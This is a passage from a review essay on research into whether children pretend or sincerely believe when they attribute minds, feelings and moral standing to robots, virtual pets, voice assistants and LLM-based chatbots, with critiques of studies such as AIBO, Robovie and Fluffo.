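The four explanations concern what the child is doing. A separate theory, set out in *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007), uses three factors to predict when children or adults will anthropomorphise. Jayathilake and Ma use these factors to sort the features of children's chatbots.

The first is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to apply, which Epley and colleagues call elicited agent knowledge. People know human experience best and use it to make sense of unfamiliar things. A chatbot encourages this when it has a name and a voice, refers to itself as "I" or comes with a life story. Jayathilake and Ma found such human-like features in 19 of the 35 studies they reviewed. One chatbot in the review played Noel, a twelve-year-old with low vision.

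Effectance motivation is the wish to understand and predict what something will do. In the five studies of *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues made things seem less predictable and found that people anthropomorphised them more. A chatbot that answers the same question differently each time should have this effect. Jayathilake and Ma instead link effectance motivation to tutoring that adapts to the child, which 14 studies described, because they say it reduces her uncertainty. This seems to get the theory partly backwards, since a toy that reduces her uncertainty should also reduce her need to imagine a mind in order to predict it.

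The last factor is sociality motivation, or the wish for company. Sixteen studies described chatbot features that appeal to this wish, such as introducing themselves as "your AI friend", offering encouragement and never seeming to judge. If Epley and colleagues are right, lonely children are the most likely to see a chatbot as a friend.

Making a chatbot look less human may do little to stop children from attributing human qualities to it. Ten studies used characters such as an emu, a penguin or a friendly tree, and Jayathilake and Ma argue that coherent conversation is enough to make children anthropomorphise them. Their review cannot establish that, because it collected features that researchers had described and did not test the effect of removing one. Most of the studies were also short, and few included children under six.

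### Who decides what the friend says

Severson and Carlson doubt that children are pretending with robots, mainly because children have so little creative control over them. A robot's personality is built in, so a child does not project one onto it as she does with a stuffed bear. Children do pretend with ready-made characters such as Batman and Cinderella, but Severson and Carlson say they typically do so by pretending to be the character. They add that a child who helped to build or control a robot, and so gave it its personality, might treat it much like a personified toy. A chatbot that let a child invent its character would presumably fall somewhere between a robot with a built-in personality and a personified toy.

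This argument weakens the case for pretence but does not defeat it, because people can pretend with a character whose lines they don't write. Clark and Fischer describe a 1964 television appearance in which the ventriloquist Edgar Bergen had his dummy, Charlie McCarthy, ask Bergen's daughter Candice to go dancing. She replied, "Great idea!" She did not choose the dummy's lines, but she knew that her father was speaking for it. Children who play together also respond to lines they did not choose, but the other child has agreed to the game and can end it.

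The girl with the talking toy has less evidence about where its words come from. She did not write the toy's answer, and she cannot see anyone else writing it. Clark and Fischer note that the controls of a social robot are hidden, and some users have no idea who is responsible for what it says.

Creative control is only one of several ways in which a chatbot differs from a child's other companions.

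| Companion | Who decides what it says | Does it respond to the child? | What does it remember? | Can it refuse? | Who profits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible friend | The child | Only as she imagines | Whatever she decides | Yes, if she imagines it refusing | Nobody |
| Stuffed toy | The child, perhaps guided by its design | Only as she imagines | Whatever she decides | Yes, if she imagines it refusing | The maker, when it sells the toy |
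| Television character | Scriptwriters | No, though it may pause as if listening | Whatever the script includes | No, because it cannot hear a request | The broadcaster and the owner of the character |
| Chatbot | A model, within limits set by the company and prompted by the child | Yes | Whatever the product stores and gives back to the model | It can turn down a request, but usually has to reply | The company, often for as long as she keeps using it |
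| Human friend | The friend | Yes | Whatever the friend remembers | Yes, and can also walk away | Usually nobody |

Unlike many invisible friends, a chatbot is available whenever the child wants it, and the company that runs it may have a reason to keep her talking. A company that charges a monthly fee earns more if she stays attached, whereas a toymaker earns the same from selling a stuffed bear however long she loves it.

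### Santa Claus and the chatbot's word

Children understand from about age four that characters in stories are not real. Severson and Carlson mention Santa Claus and the Tooth Fairy as exceptions, since many children sincerely believe in them without ever meeting them. Children did not invent Santa, and they believe in him mainly because adults they trust encourage the belief and say that he exists.

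A chatbot can tell a child that it has feelings. If a girl asks whether it was lonely and it replies that it missed her, the claim comes from what seems to be the best-informed source. She might treat the reply as part of a game, but she might also believe it. Children already ask chatbots whether they are happy, and those in *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025) rated one fairly highly on its ability to know and perceive things. A child who thinks a chatbot knows a lot may suppose that it also knows how it feels.

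Some evidence suggests that what children learn about a machine changes what they believe about it. In *Weaving a Theory of Artificial Minds*, Bharadwaj and Dubé (2024) review 70 articles on how children understand such systems and describe an experiment in which greater openness about a robot's machine capabilities led children to rate it as less alive. This result does not show that a chatbot that claims feelings will make children see it as more alive by a similar amount, particularly if they have already decided that it is a machine.

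The comparison with Santa is also imperfect because a child has to find the toy somewhat credible before believing what it says, whereas parents already have that credibility. Bharadwaj and Dubé cite research in which parents strongly influenced how intelligent their children thought a system was. The closest parallel to Santa would be a toy that tells the girl it missed her, comes in packaging that describes it as a friend, and was given to her by a father who tells her to wish it good night. A five-year-old would hear all three as agreeing, even though each may be a joke or a sales pitch.

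### The argument over the word "parasocial"

Many researchers call a child's attachment to a chatbot parasocial. Horton and Wohl introduced the term in 1956 for the feeling of knowing a performer on a screen. They described the interaction as "one-sided, non-dialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development". Children's television imitates conversation to encourage the feeling. *Socializing Artificial Intelligence* (Issues in Science and Technology) describes how a character asks a question, pauses, and then acts as if it had heard the child's answer.

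The term "parasocial" has since spread to machines that respond to what the child says. Bharadwaj and Dubé cite a suggestion that children form parasocial relationships with voice assistants because they anthropomorphise them. Digital Wellness Lab's *New Research* describes experiments with a maths game in which researchers called the child's relationship with a character parasocial even when the character's replies depended on what the child had done. Cambridge Dictionary made "parasocial" its word of the year for 2025, with a definition that includes artificial intelligence.

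Banks (2026), in *Ghosting the Machine*, argues that it is a mistake to call relationships with chatbots parasocial. Horton and Wohl used the term for viewers who could not affect the performer, whereas a person and a chatbot each respond to what the other has just said. Banks defines reciprocity as exchange in which each side's contribution depends on the other's. Neither side has to be human or have intentions. Many chatbots, she points out, cannot avoid reciprocating, because they are designed to always respond. She thinks that people now use "parasocial" to mean unreal, and that this leads researchers to measure the wrong things and stigmatises users.

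Banks answers three objections. The first is that the relationship is unequal, and she replies that the relationship between a parent and a child is unequal too. The second is that a chatbot is a fiction, and she replies that users know it is a machine and take this into account. The third is that users merely project feelings onto the chatbot, and she replies that people also do this with dogs, but nobody calls having a dog parasocial.

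Banks is right that the exchange is not one-sided in Horton and Wohl's sense, because the girl's words change the toy's reply, as they could not with a cartoon. But Banks's definition of reciprocity is so thin that a vending machine arguably meets it. She acknowledges that it is minimal and considers this a strength, since it avoids questions about consciousness that nobody can settle. Her claim that both sides develop also needs qualifying for a typical toy, because the girl may change a good deal while the toy only adds to its stored notes.

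Her answer about fiction is least convincing for children, because the four explanations differ on whether a five-year-old knows what the toy is and remembers it while the toy is telling her that it was lonely. Still, "parasocial" is a poor word for the child's situation, partly because it makes the toy sound too much like television. Unlike a cartoon character, the toy can find out that she is lonely and ask her to stay a little longer.

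## Experiments with robots, virtual characters and stuffed toys

Besides interviewing a child, an experimenter can test whether she is pretending with a machine by also giving her an ordinary toy and comparing how she treats the two. Almost everyone accepts that a child who attributes opinions to a stuffed dog is pretending. Her behaviour with the dog therefore shows what pretence looks like, and anything she does only with the machine needs another explanation.

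The machines in these experiments predate chatbots built on large language models. They include a robot dog that could not talk, a robot dinosaur, a virtual pet on a games console and a humanoid robot that talked only through a hidden operator. The results are good evidence about how children treat things that move and react, but weaker evidence about how they treat things that can talk with them about their day.

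### A robot dog and a stuffed dog

AIBO was a robot dog that Sony sold for about $1,500. It could walk after a pink ball, kick it, offer a paw and signal emotions with lights. In *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues studied 80 children, aged about three to six, in 45-minute sessions with AIBO and a plush dog of roughly the same size. Each child played with one dog for two or three minutes, then kept playing while an interviewer asked whether the dog could feel happy, whether it could be the child's friend and whether it was all right to hit it. The child then did the same with the other dog.

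The children said much the same about both dogs but behaved quite differently towards them.

| What the children said or did | AIBO | Stuffed dog |
|---|---|---|
| Said it was alive or could die (average across questions) | 25% | 20% |
| Said it had thoughts, intentions or feelings | 66% | 64% |
| Said they could be friends with it or turn to it when sad | 76% | 82% |
| Said it was wrong to hit or neglect it | 63% | 67% |
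| Showed it affection | 294 times | 310 times |
| Tried to get a response from it | 683 times | 180 times |
| Moved it about or made its noises | 20 times | 207 times |
| Flinched from it or acted warily | 143 times | once |
| Handled it roughly | 39 times | 184 times |

The children behaved differently with the two dogs, although their interview answers alone could suggest that they were pretending with both, or that they sincerely believed both had minds. When they pretended with the stuffed dog, they had to supply its responses themselves, but they expected AIBO to respond on its own. One child threw a toy, told the stuffed dog "Go get it!" and then picked the dog up and hopped it across the floor. Another saw AIBO looking for its ball, put the ball in front of it and said "Kick it!"

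Kahn and Friedman's team took this as evidence that children were not just playing an imaginary game with AIBO. It is, but it is stronger evidence of what children think about the robot's movement than of what they think about its mind. A child who waits for AIBO to kick a ball has correctly noticed that it can. People flinch at a jack-in-the-box without thinking it means them harm. Children also have little reason to hop a robot across the floor when it can walk, and a plush toy is more inviting to throw than a hard machine.

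The spoken answers may be even less reliable. In Gelman and colleagues' study, the rock seemed to show the three-year-olds that the questions were serious. This interview included nothing similar, and the children were playing as they answered. Some of those who said that the stuffed dog had feelings were probably still pretending, and some who said it about AIBO may have been pretending too.

Slightly older children also made the distinction in words. *Children's Understanding of Robots*, a conference poster by Barker, Severson and Lindner (2018), reports on 90 children aged five, seven and nine who played with a dinosaur puppet and with Pleo, a robot baby dinosaur. Pleo is about 15 inches long and, according to KNKX (2013), nuzzles people, tracks their movements and sometimes curls up and falls asleep. The children spent 39% of their free play making the puppet act and 7% making the robot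 act. They spent 23% of their time with the robot in exchanges that called for it to respond. In the interviews, they rated Pleo higher than the puppet on being alive, perceiving things and having mental states. They did not attribute biological characteristics to either, and thought both would make good friends.

### Asking children to stop pretending

For an unpublished 2010 dissertation, Rachel Severson, a psychologist who worked on several of these studies, asked children directly whether they were pretending. *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, by Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, describes the method. Whenever a child of seven or ten said, for example, that Pleo could feel, Severson asked whether the child had to pretend that it could. She asked the same about a dog, a stuffed animal, a tree and a computer. Children said they were pretending about the stuffed animal but not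 about Pleo. This is probably the most direct evidence that school-age children mean what they say about a robot, though it depends on their knowing when they are pretending.

In *Make-Believe and Machine Minds*, Sweezy (2025) tested whether younger children are pretending when they say a robot has thoughts and feelings. She asked 45 children aged three to five about the mental states of a child, a robot or a doll, then asked again after offering a prize for saying what they actually believed. If the children had been pretending about the robot, they should have attributed fewer thoughts and feelings to it the second time, but overall the prize made no difference.

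However, children who passed a false-belief task credited their character with more mental states the second time, whether it was a child, a robot or a doll. *People, Robots, and Dolls* (Garmon, Sweezy and Severson, 2026) reports the same pattern. It is hard to see why honesty would lead children to credit a doll with more mental states. Perhaps children who are good at working out what others think guessed that an adult who repeats a question wants a fuller answer. With only about 15 children for each character, the experiment is too small to settle whether three-year-olds are pretending about robots.

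### Older children, AIBO and a live dog

*What do children make of robot dogs?* (Jarrett, 2009) describes an experiment in which Gail Melson and colleagues filmed 72 children aged 7 to 15 with the robot dog AIBO and with an Australian Shepherd, for 45 minutes each. More than 80% of the children talked to AIBO and gave it commands as often as they did the live dog, and nearly half stroked it gently at least once. But they also prodded it and picked it up like an object, and they saw the live dog as more real and alive. *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot* (Shen, 2015) adds that they spent more time near the live dog and touching it. The older the children were, the less real AIBO seemed to them.

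The children were no more willing to say that it was all right to hit AIBO than to hit the live dog. On a wider set of questions, 76% gave answers that treated AIBO as deserving moral concern, compared with 86% for the live dog. The Robovie researchers, some of whom had worked on this experiment, later pointed out a flaw in those questions. Two of the five were about whether it would be all right to throw AIBO in the garbage or destroy it, and a child might object to doing that to any expensive computer. For their next study, they designed questions to distinguish concern for a robot from dislike of waste.

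### Robovie and the closet

Robovie is a humanoid robot with arms, moving eyes and wheels. In the study by Kahn and colleagues, 90 children (30 each aged 9, 12 and 15) met it one at a time for about 15 minutes. Robovie shook hands, showed the child an aquarium, talked about its interest in coral, played a guessing game and asked for a hug, which 94% of the children gave. Then an adult came in during Robovie's turn at the game and said it had to go into the closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair. The adult replied that Robovie was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it. Robovie said this hurt its feelings and that it was scared of the dark closet, but the adult put it in the closet anyway.

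An interviewer then talked with each child for 50 minutes.

| What the children said about Robovie | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| It can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% | 77% |
| I could trust it with a secret | 60% | 60% | 50% | 57% |
| Stopping its turn was unfair to it | 90% | 100% | 73% | 88% |
| It was wrong to put it in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
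| It should get paid if it teaches all day | 50% | 50% | 24% | 42% |
| It should have the vote | 53% | 27% | 20% | 33% |
| Nobody should be able to own it | 13% | 20% | 10% | 14% |

Most of the children thought that the adult should have let Robovie finish its turn, but also that a person could own and sell it. Fewer children objected to putting Robovie in the closet than to putting a person there, which 98% said would be wrong, but nobody objected to putting a broom there. The researchers also applied a stricter test, which removes most of the ambiguity about whether children objected only because Robovie was an expensive computer. To pass it, a child had to say that putting Robovie in the closet was wrong, that it would still be wrong in a country where people did this all the time, and that the reason was fairness to Robovie or harm to it. On this test, 31% of the children made a moral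 objection on Robovie's behalf, compared with 74% on behalf of a person.

The nine- and twelve-year-olds did not differ significantly, but the fifteen-year-olds were less inclined to see Robovie as having a mind, being a social partner or deserving moral concern. Almost half of the fifteen-year-olds (14 of 30) were in a group that attributed fairly little of any of these qualities to Robovie, compared with 11 of the 60 younger children. Kahn and colleagues warn against concluding that children simply grow out of such ideas, because more than half of the fifteen-year-olds still saw Robovie as a mental, social and partly moral being. That summary is generous, since only 43% of the fifteen-year-olds said that Robovie had feelings, although it fits their answers about friendship better.

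The researchers argue that the children were not pretending, because they stuck to their views for an hour, even when the interviewer challenged them, and their behaviour matched what they said. But children can keep up a game for an hour, so persistence proves little. The match between words and behaviour was also incomplete. When the adult led Robovie away, the coders recorded spoken reactions from at most 4% of the children, although more than half later said that this was wrong. However, a child may hesitate to contradict a strange adult in a laboratory, whatever she thinks of the robot.

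Earlier in the session, Robovie had complimented each child on their orange shoes, although the shoes were not orange, and 58% of the children did not correct the mistake. Asked why, more than a third of these said that they had wanted to be polite or that the situation was awkward. One child said, "I just sort of met him." These children could give a reason for their tact, even if some of them thought of it only afterwards, whereas Nass and Moon would call it mindless habit.

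The study's results are hard to apply to other machines because the operator's script had Robovie tell every child that its feelings were hurt, and there was no comparison group in which it went without protest. It is therefore unclear how many children would have credited it with feelings if it had not claimed to have them. Aguiar describes an experiment by Nathan Freier that suggests such claims affect children's judgments. An adult told off an on-screen character for a mistake at tic-tac-toe, and school-age children called this morally wrong in the version where the character expressed hurt feelings.

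The other difficulty is that a person supplied Robovie's half of the conversation. Near the end, the interviewer said another child thought somebody at a nearby computer was controlling the robot, and asked whether that child was right. 81% of the participants said no. They were wrong, though a child who said the same of a chatbot today would usually be right. Although the study is more than a decade old, Robovie's conversation makes the robot a closer parallel to a chatbot than AIBO was.

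### Do children outgrow concern for robots?

A thing has moral standing if it matters for its own sake, so that hurting it wrongs the thing itself and not only its owner. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom used stories instead of a live robot to study how judgements of moral standing change with age. In their first experiment, 116 children aged 4 to 13 heard about a boy who pushed a character named Drew to the ground and called him a mean name. Depending on the group, Drew was another boy, a robot or a toy bear.

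On a scale from 0 (not hurt) to 3 (hurt a lot), the children gave an average of 2.8 for the boy, 2.4 for the robot and 2.0 for the bear. The 156 adults who answered the same questions gave 2.3, 0.8 and 0.9, so they rated the robot about the same as the bear.

In a further experiment with 148 children aged five to ten, older children distinguished more sharply than younger ones between the boy and the robot when they judged whether it was all right to push Drew or call him names. They were also less likely to say that the robot could feel fear or hunger. Their belief that it could control itself or tell right from wrong also declined with age, but more slowly. The adults showed the same split more strongly, rating the robot at 1.8 out of 3 for abilities such as planning and remembering but only 0.3 for feelings such as fear and happiness. As people get older, they seem to attribute less feeling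 to robots and, to a lesser extent, less intelligence.

Reinecke and colleagues also gave 151 children four tokens each, which they could exchange for a prize or share with a boy, a robot, a toy bear or a rock. The researchers hoped that children would pretend less when they had to give something up than when they only answered questions. Older children favoured the boy over the others more than younger children did. But on average, children gave the robot and the bear nearly as much as the boy, and a few gave tokens to the rock. The researchers acknowledge that using tokens did not fully succeed in discouraging pretence. An experimenter was watching, which may have made the children more generous. Young children also gave the bear high ratings, so their ratings of the robot may reflect pretence too.

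Children also appear to show more moral concern for a character with a physical body. Shen had 120 children, aged either eight to nine or fourteen to fifteen, spend time with a commercial humanoid robot or a similar character on a screen. An adult then hit the robot or the on-screen character with a book. Most of the children who saw the robot hit judged this morally wrong. Children were less likely to say so about the on-screen character, and teenagers were less likely than younger children to say so about either. A chatbot in a plush toy might therefore arouse more concern than the same chatbot on a phone.

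The decline with age is fairly consistent across studies, but its timing varies. Reinecke and colleagues saw it between the ages of five and ten, while the twelve-year-olds who met Robovie attributed as much to the robot as the nine-year-olds did. Children may hold such beliefs for longer when they meet a talkative robot than when they hear a story about one, but the difference may also arise because the studies asked different questions. Each study compared different children at different ages, so a gap between nine-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds could partly reflect the technology each group grew up with. These studies also cannot show whether a particular child changes her mind.

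### A virtual dog and a virtual child

Aguiar and her adviser, Marjorie Taylor, used two pugs to test whether a responsive machine makes a better companion than an unresponsive toy. If it does, children should prefer it for the things friends do. One pug was a stuffed animal, and the other was a virtual dog in Nintendogs, a handheld console game. The virtual dog gets tired and dirty, needs food and baths, and licks the screen.

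A guessing game replaced a long run of yes-or-no questions. Preschoolers watched a video of a child who owned both dogs and made remarks such as "I love him". After each remark, they guessed which dog the child meant. In the first study, the 16 children could also answer that it might be either. They often did, and they clearly favoured the stuffed dog only for hugging and sleeping with at night. In the second study, the 33 children had to choose one dog.

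| Remark in the video | Guessed the stuffed dog | Guessed the virtual dog |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging it makes me feel safe | 27 | 6 |
| It protects me | 25 | 8 |
| I love it | 24 | 9 |
| It keeps me company when I am lonely | 23 | 10 |
| I tell it my secrets | 18 | 13 |
| It's a really good friend | 15 | 17 |
| It entertains me | 9 | 24 |
| It always wants to play, even when I'm busy | 7 | 26 |

The children favoured the stuffed dog for comfort, protection and love, and the virtual dog for fun. When they could choose a dog to play with, 25 of the 33 asked for the virtual one, so boredom with the game does not explain why they favoured the stuffed dog in other respects. They evidently distinguished between the toy they most wanted to play with and the one a child would love.

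Some of the stuffed dog's advantage was physical, because children can't hug a dog on a screen. They did not favour either dog for friendship or sharing secrets, which are closer to what people do with a chatbot. Children showed a clear preference on nine of the 25 remarks about the dogs. Chance alone would have produced about one, so the preferences as a whole are unlikely to be a fluke, though any single result from 33 children is less secure.

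Aguiar then asked 30 children aged five to eight about human characters. Each child saw pictures of a real child, a child on a video call, a virtual child in a video game and a doll. Designers had made all the pictures from photographs of the same few children and varied which face went with which kind of character, so that an appealing face could not explain the results. The children sorted statements about each character into four boxes, from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". They favoured the doll over the virtual child for love, companionship and sharing private thoughts. They also favoured it for friendship that goes both ways, even though a character in a game can respond.

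These experiments give little reason for confidence that children would still prefer the doll if the virtual child could hold a good conversation. The virtual dog could not talk, and the virtual child was only a picture and a sentence of description. The children had never interacted with the virtual child, so they had to judge it by the kind of thing it was. Robovie did converse well, with a person's help, and 84% of the children who met it said they might like to spend time with it if they were lonely. But those children were older, and nobody offered them a doll for comparison.

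The answer may depend on why the doll and the stuffed dog did better. Aguiar suggests that programming may hinder a relationship by limiting what a child can do with a character. If she means that scripted characters are repetitive, a chatbot largely solves the problem. But if children love a toy partly because they have complete creative control over it, better conversation will not help and could make things worse, because a toy that talks fluently will express many opinions the child never gave it.

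Researchers could separate these explanations by giving children three versions of the same plush toy, one silent, one with a few recorded phrases and one capable of open-ended conversation. After several weeks, they would ask which toys the children confided in and took to bed. If repetitiveness is the problem, children should choose the toy with recorded phrases least often and the conversational toy at least as often as the silent one. If creative control matters most, they should choose the silent toy most often. Children seem most likely to favor the conversational toy for secrets, because they were already almost evenly split over whether secrets belonged with a stuffed dog or a virtual dog that couldn't talk. At bedtime, they would probably still prefer the stuffed dog to a chatbot on a phone, but that preference might not hold against an AI toy that is also soft.

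### Children with invisible friends

The averages above don't show differences between children. Before playing with Pleo and the puppet, the 90 children answered questions about what kinds of things have minds and about their own pretend play. Severson and Woodard used these answers to see whether children with imaginary companions were more inclined to attribute minds to machines.

Children answered one set of eight questions about whether a car does things on purpose, a television has feelings, a robot knows what it is and a computer thinks for itself, with similar questions about the wind, a mountain, the ocean and a tree. Each answer scored from 0 for "no" to 3 for "a lot". Most children were sceptical, and the average score was 0.6. Among the four machines, the robot scored highest with the five-year-olds (1.2) and seven-year-olds (0.9), while the nine-year-olds rated the computer slightly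 higher than the robot.

The 19 children with an invisible friend scored higher on these questions than the 46 whose companion was a toy. Severson and Woodard suggest that inventing a friend from nothing takes more imagination than giving a personality to a toy bear, which already has a face and a shape. Children who often invent friends may find it easier to imagine a mind in a computer or a mountain. Another 22 children had no companion but pretended to be other people, animals or machines, and their scores did not differ significantly from those of the children with invisible friends.

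The result should be treated with caution because a few unusual children could strongly affect the average of a group of 19. The study is also correlational, so it cannot show that having an invisible friend makes children see minds in machines. Seeing minds in machines might instead make children more likely to have an invisible friend, or another trait, such as a readiness to say yes to strange questions, might explain both. Half of the questions were about nature, so the score does not measure beliefs about technology alone.

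The children with toy companions had the lowest scores. Their play is the closest to what a child does with an AI toy, but the scores don't show that these children would be the least likely to believe that such a toy has a mind. The questions were about cars, televisions and mountains, none of which would tell a child "I missed you", as an AI toy might.

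## Experiments and interviews with AI chatbots

None of the machines in those experiments could hold a conversation on its own. Studies of children talking with a language model are recent. Of the 35 that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed, one came out in 2023 and the rest in 2024 or 2025. Before that, the talking machine most children knew was the voice assistant.

### Voice assistants

In *The minds of machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) showed 127 children aged 4 to 11 short videos of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, a Roomba vacuum cleaner and a humanoid robot called Nao. They then asked whether each one could think, get scared or feel hungry, and whether it was all right to hit it or yell at it. Answers were scored from 0 (no) to 3 (a lot). For thinking and knowing good from bad, children rated Alexa (1.1 on average) about as highly as Nao (1.2), although Alexa has no face or limbs.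 They gave Roomba 0.7. Children who said that Alexa had feelings also tended to say that it could think, but were not especially likely to say that it could feel hunger or pain. They seem to have pictured Alexa as something that thinks and feels without a body.

These scores are low, since 1 means "a little bit". The children were much firmer about how people should treat the machines, with averages of about 1.9 for all three, including the vacuum cleaner. Some of this concern was about damaging property. One ten-year-old objected to yelling because "the microphone sensors might break if you yell too loudly", but another said the robot would feel really sad. Older children gave lower scores on every measure.

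The children's ideas about programming matter more for chatbots. Flanagan and colleagues told them that somebody had programmed each machine to do a particular thing, then asked whether it had to do it or could choose not to. 58% said that Alexa could choose not to. In a story where Alexa said something that made a person cry, 79% said that it could have chosen not to. Children began to see programming as a limit on what a machine does only at around eight, and applied this to causing harm only at around ten. The experimenter explained to 16 puzzled children that "programmed" means that someone made the machine do something, and 13 of them still said that it could do otherwise. Sixteen children are too few to show much, but the larger result suggests that a child who says a chatbot is programmed may not mean that it has no will of its own.

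Dietz, Outa and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of AI Mind*, adapted the false-belief task to find out whether children think two smart speakers have one mind or two. In their videos, a man called Scotty tells a speaker in his office, named Paisia, that his favourite song is "The Wheels on the Bus". He then tells a second speaker in the dining room, with the same name and voice, that his favourite is actually "The Itsy Bitsy Spider". Back in the office, he asks the first speaker to play his favourite song. In another version, two women play the Paisias.

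The woman in the office has not heard about the change, so she should play the old song. The speaker in the office should play the new one, because connected speakers in one house can draw on the same stored information. Most of the 57 adults saw this difference, but the 131 children, aged three to eight, did not. By the age of five, they expected the speaker to play the old song, as a person would. Having several connected speakers at home made no clear difference to the children's answers.

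Dietz and colleagues conclude that children at first reason about conversational AI as they do about people. They may be right, but a child who thought of the speakers as two notebooks would give the same answer, because writing in one notebook does not change the other. The experiment is better evidence that young children don't know the device relies on the company's computers. A girl who whispers a secret to a plush toy probably assumes that the secret stays inside the toy.

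### A voice without a body

In *What makes children perceive or not perceive minds in generative AI?*, Xu, Thomas and colleagues (2025) compared a language model with people. Each of 119 children aged four to eight made up stories with one of three partners: an AI that talked through a speaker, a person in the room, or a hidden person heard only through a speaker.

The hidden person makes the experiment informative. If children talk differently to an AI than to a woman sitting beside them, the reason might be how the AI talks, or only that it has no face to look at. Children can't see the hidden person's face either, so if they treat her differently from the AI, something in the words or the voice must be the cause. Comparing her with the visible person shows how much seeing a body matters when both partners are human.

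Children clearly distinguished the visible person from the AI in how they communicated and how they perceived their partner. They also distinguished the hidden person from the AI, but the differences were subtler. Children judged how human their partner was from its language and features of speech such as tone when they couldn't see it, but appearance mattered more when they could.

When a child treats a chatbot less like a person than she treats an adult next to her, she may therefore be responding largely to not having an adult beside her. The experiment does not show that any child mistook the AI for a human being, since a child can give two partners similar ratings without thinking that they are the same kind of thing. Xu and colleagues also did not test a partner like an AI toy bear, which gives the voice a face and a body, but not human ones.

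Words alone probably give children little help in telling a chatbot from a human. In *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) showed 37 children aged six to ten a mixture of short texts and pictures. The children knew that half came from a teacher or another human source and half from a "SmartBot". They identified the source correctly 49% of the time, no better than chance, while adults were correct 59% of the time. Children who used more technology at home did worse, so familiarity with devices does not seem to teach this skill.

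### When the conversation goes wrong

Mistakes give children a better clue that they are talking to a machine. In *I Said Knight, Not Night!*, Li, Thomas and colleagues (2024) recorded 71 children aged four to eight making up stories with either OpenAI's GPT-4 on a smart speaker or an experimenter sitting beside them, for about 20 minutes. The researchers looked for breakdowns, where one side misunderstood the other or the exchange stalled, and for the child's attempts to repair them.

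Breakdowns happened more often with the AI, and about two-thirds of those came from unclear or misheard speech. The children also attempted fewer repairs with the AI, 45 over 105 breakdowns, compared with 58 over 74 breakdowns with the person.

The children also made repairs differently with the person and the AI. They repeated themselves in about half of their repairs with the person but in only 9% of those with the AI, and they more often asked the AI what it meant. In about nine cases they went along with the AI's mistake, which no child did with the person. For example, when the AI heard one child's "Perhaps" as "a hat" and asked what colour the hat was, the child smiled awkwardly and answered, "Yellow."

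Li and colleagues suggest that children expect less of an AI and so don't correct its misunderstandings. This explanation fits the data, but the child with the yellow hat might also have been acting out of politeness, as some children said they had when Robovie got the colour of their shoes wrong. The comparison is also flawed because the human partner was visible and the AI was not. Xu and colleagues used a hidden person to avoid this problem.

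Before the session, the children answered questions about whether animals, technologies and natural things have minds. Those who attributed more mind to these things attempted more repairs, perhaps because explaining yourself makes sense only if the listener could understand you. Li and colleagues found no significant difference in this link between the two partners, though they describe it as more pronounced with the AI.

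GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer systems should mishear children less often, so the gap in breakdowns has probably narrowed.

In a third storytelling study, *Empathy or Utility* (2025), Oh, Zhang and Xu assigned 80 children aged four to eight to a human or an AI partner and afterwards asked how people should treat that partner. The children thought that both deserved moral treatment. Empathy with the person's needs and feelings motivated them to treat the person well, but they had other motives for treating the AI well. A child who says it is wrong to be mean to a chatbot therefore does not necessarily think the chatbot can suffer.

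### What five-year-olds think a chatbot can do

*Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* examined more precisely which abilities children attribute to a chatbot, and also measured their brain activity. The 23 children, aged five and six, told stories with Fluffo, an on-screen red panda whose words came from GPT-4. They also told stories with a parent, and finally with both together. Afterwards, an interviewer asked them yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and the parent could do, with five questions for each kind of ability.

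| Kind of ability | Examples | Fluffo (out of 5) | Parent (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Understanding, learning | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Perceiving | Seeing, hearing | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Imagining | Pretending, joking | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Feeling | Happiness, sadness | 3.6 | 4.9 |

The children rated the parent higher than Fluffo on every kind of ability, so they did not treat the two as equivalent. Some of the credit they gave Fluffo was reasonable, because it took in what they said and used their ideas in the story. The average score of 3.6 for feelings is more striking, because it means a typical child said yes to three or four of the five questions.

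The researchers had introduced Fluffo as a fictional character who lived in the nearby mountains. A child who says that Fluffo gets sad may be describing the character, much as she might say that Cinderella gets sad. The interview also didn't include a rock, or anything else to signal that the questions were serious. The scores show that five-year-olds readily talk about a chatbot as though it had feelings, but not how many of the children meant it.

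The researchers measured brain activity with a cap that shines near-infrared light through the scalp and detects changes in oxygen-rich blood near the surface of the brain. They were most interested in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region people use to work out what someone else knows or intends. Eighteen children provided usable recordings.

Children who gave Fluffo higher ratings for seeing and hearing had more activity on the right side of this region when they were alone with it (a correlation of 0.68). When a parent was there too, the correlation was negative (−0.66), and when children were with only the parent, there was no link. The researchers suggest that a child who thinks Fluffo can perceive her works harder to guess what it is thinking, and that a parent takes over some of that work by explaining what is going on.

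This hypothesis is sensible, but there are too few recordings to support much more than a hypothesis. With 18 children, a correlation of 0.68 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.9. The opposite result with the parent present may not be a separate finding, because the analysis measured each session against the average of all three, so a child whose activity was high in one session would tend to look low in another. The session with both partners also always came last, when Fluffo was no longer new.

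The researchers also report that children with more activity while alone with Fluffo said they felt more scared at the end. They call this result exploratory, but it is even weaker than that implies, because ratings ran from 1 to 4 and averaged 1.27, so at most four of the 22 children who answered can have chosen anything above the lowest rating.

A larger study would still not settle whether the children believed Fluffo had a mind. Activity in this region could accompany either pretence or sincere belief, because a girl who wonders what a storybook wolf is planning is also thinking about a mind, even though she knows the wolf is made up.

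What the children thought of Fluffo had no clear relation to how much they talked with it. They took more than four times as many conversational turns per minute with the parent as with Fluffo, partly because the parent and Fluffo had different conversational styles. But when the interviewer asked about their favourite session, 8 of 19 children chose the one with Fluffo alone, 7 chose Fluffo with the parent, and only 4 chose the parent alone. Novelty probably added to Fluffo's appeal, since only two of the 23 children had used a chatbot before.

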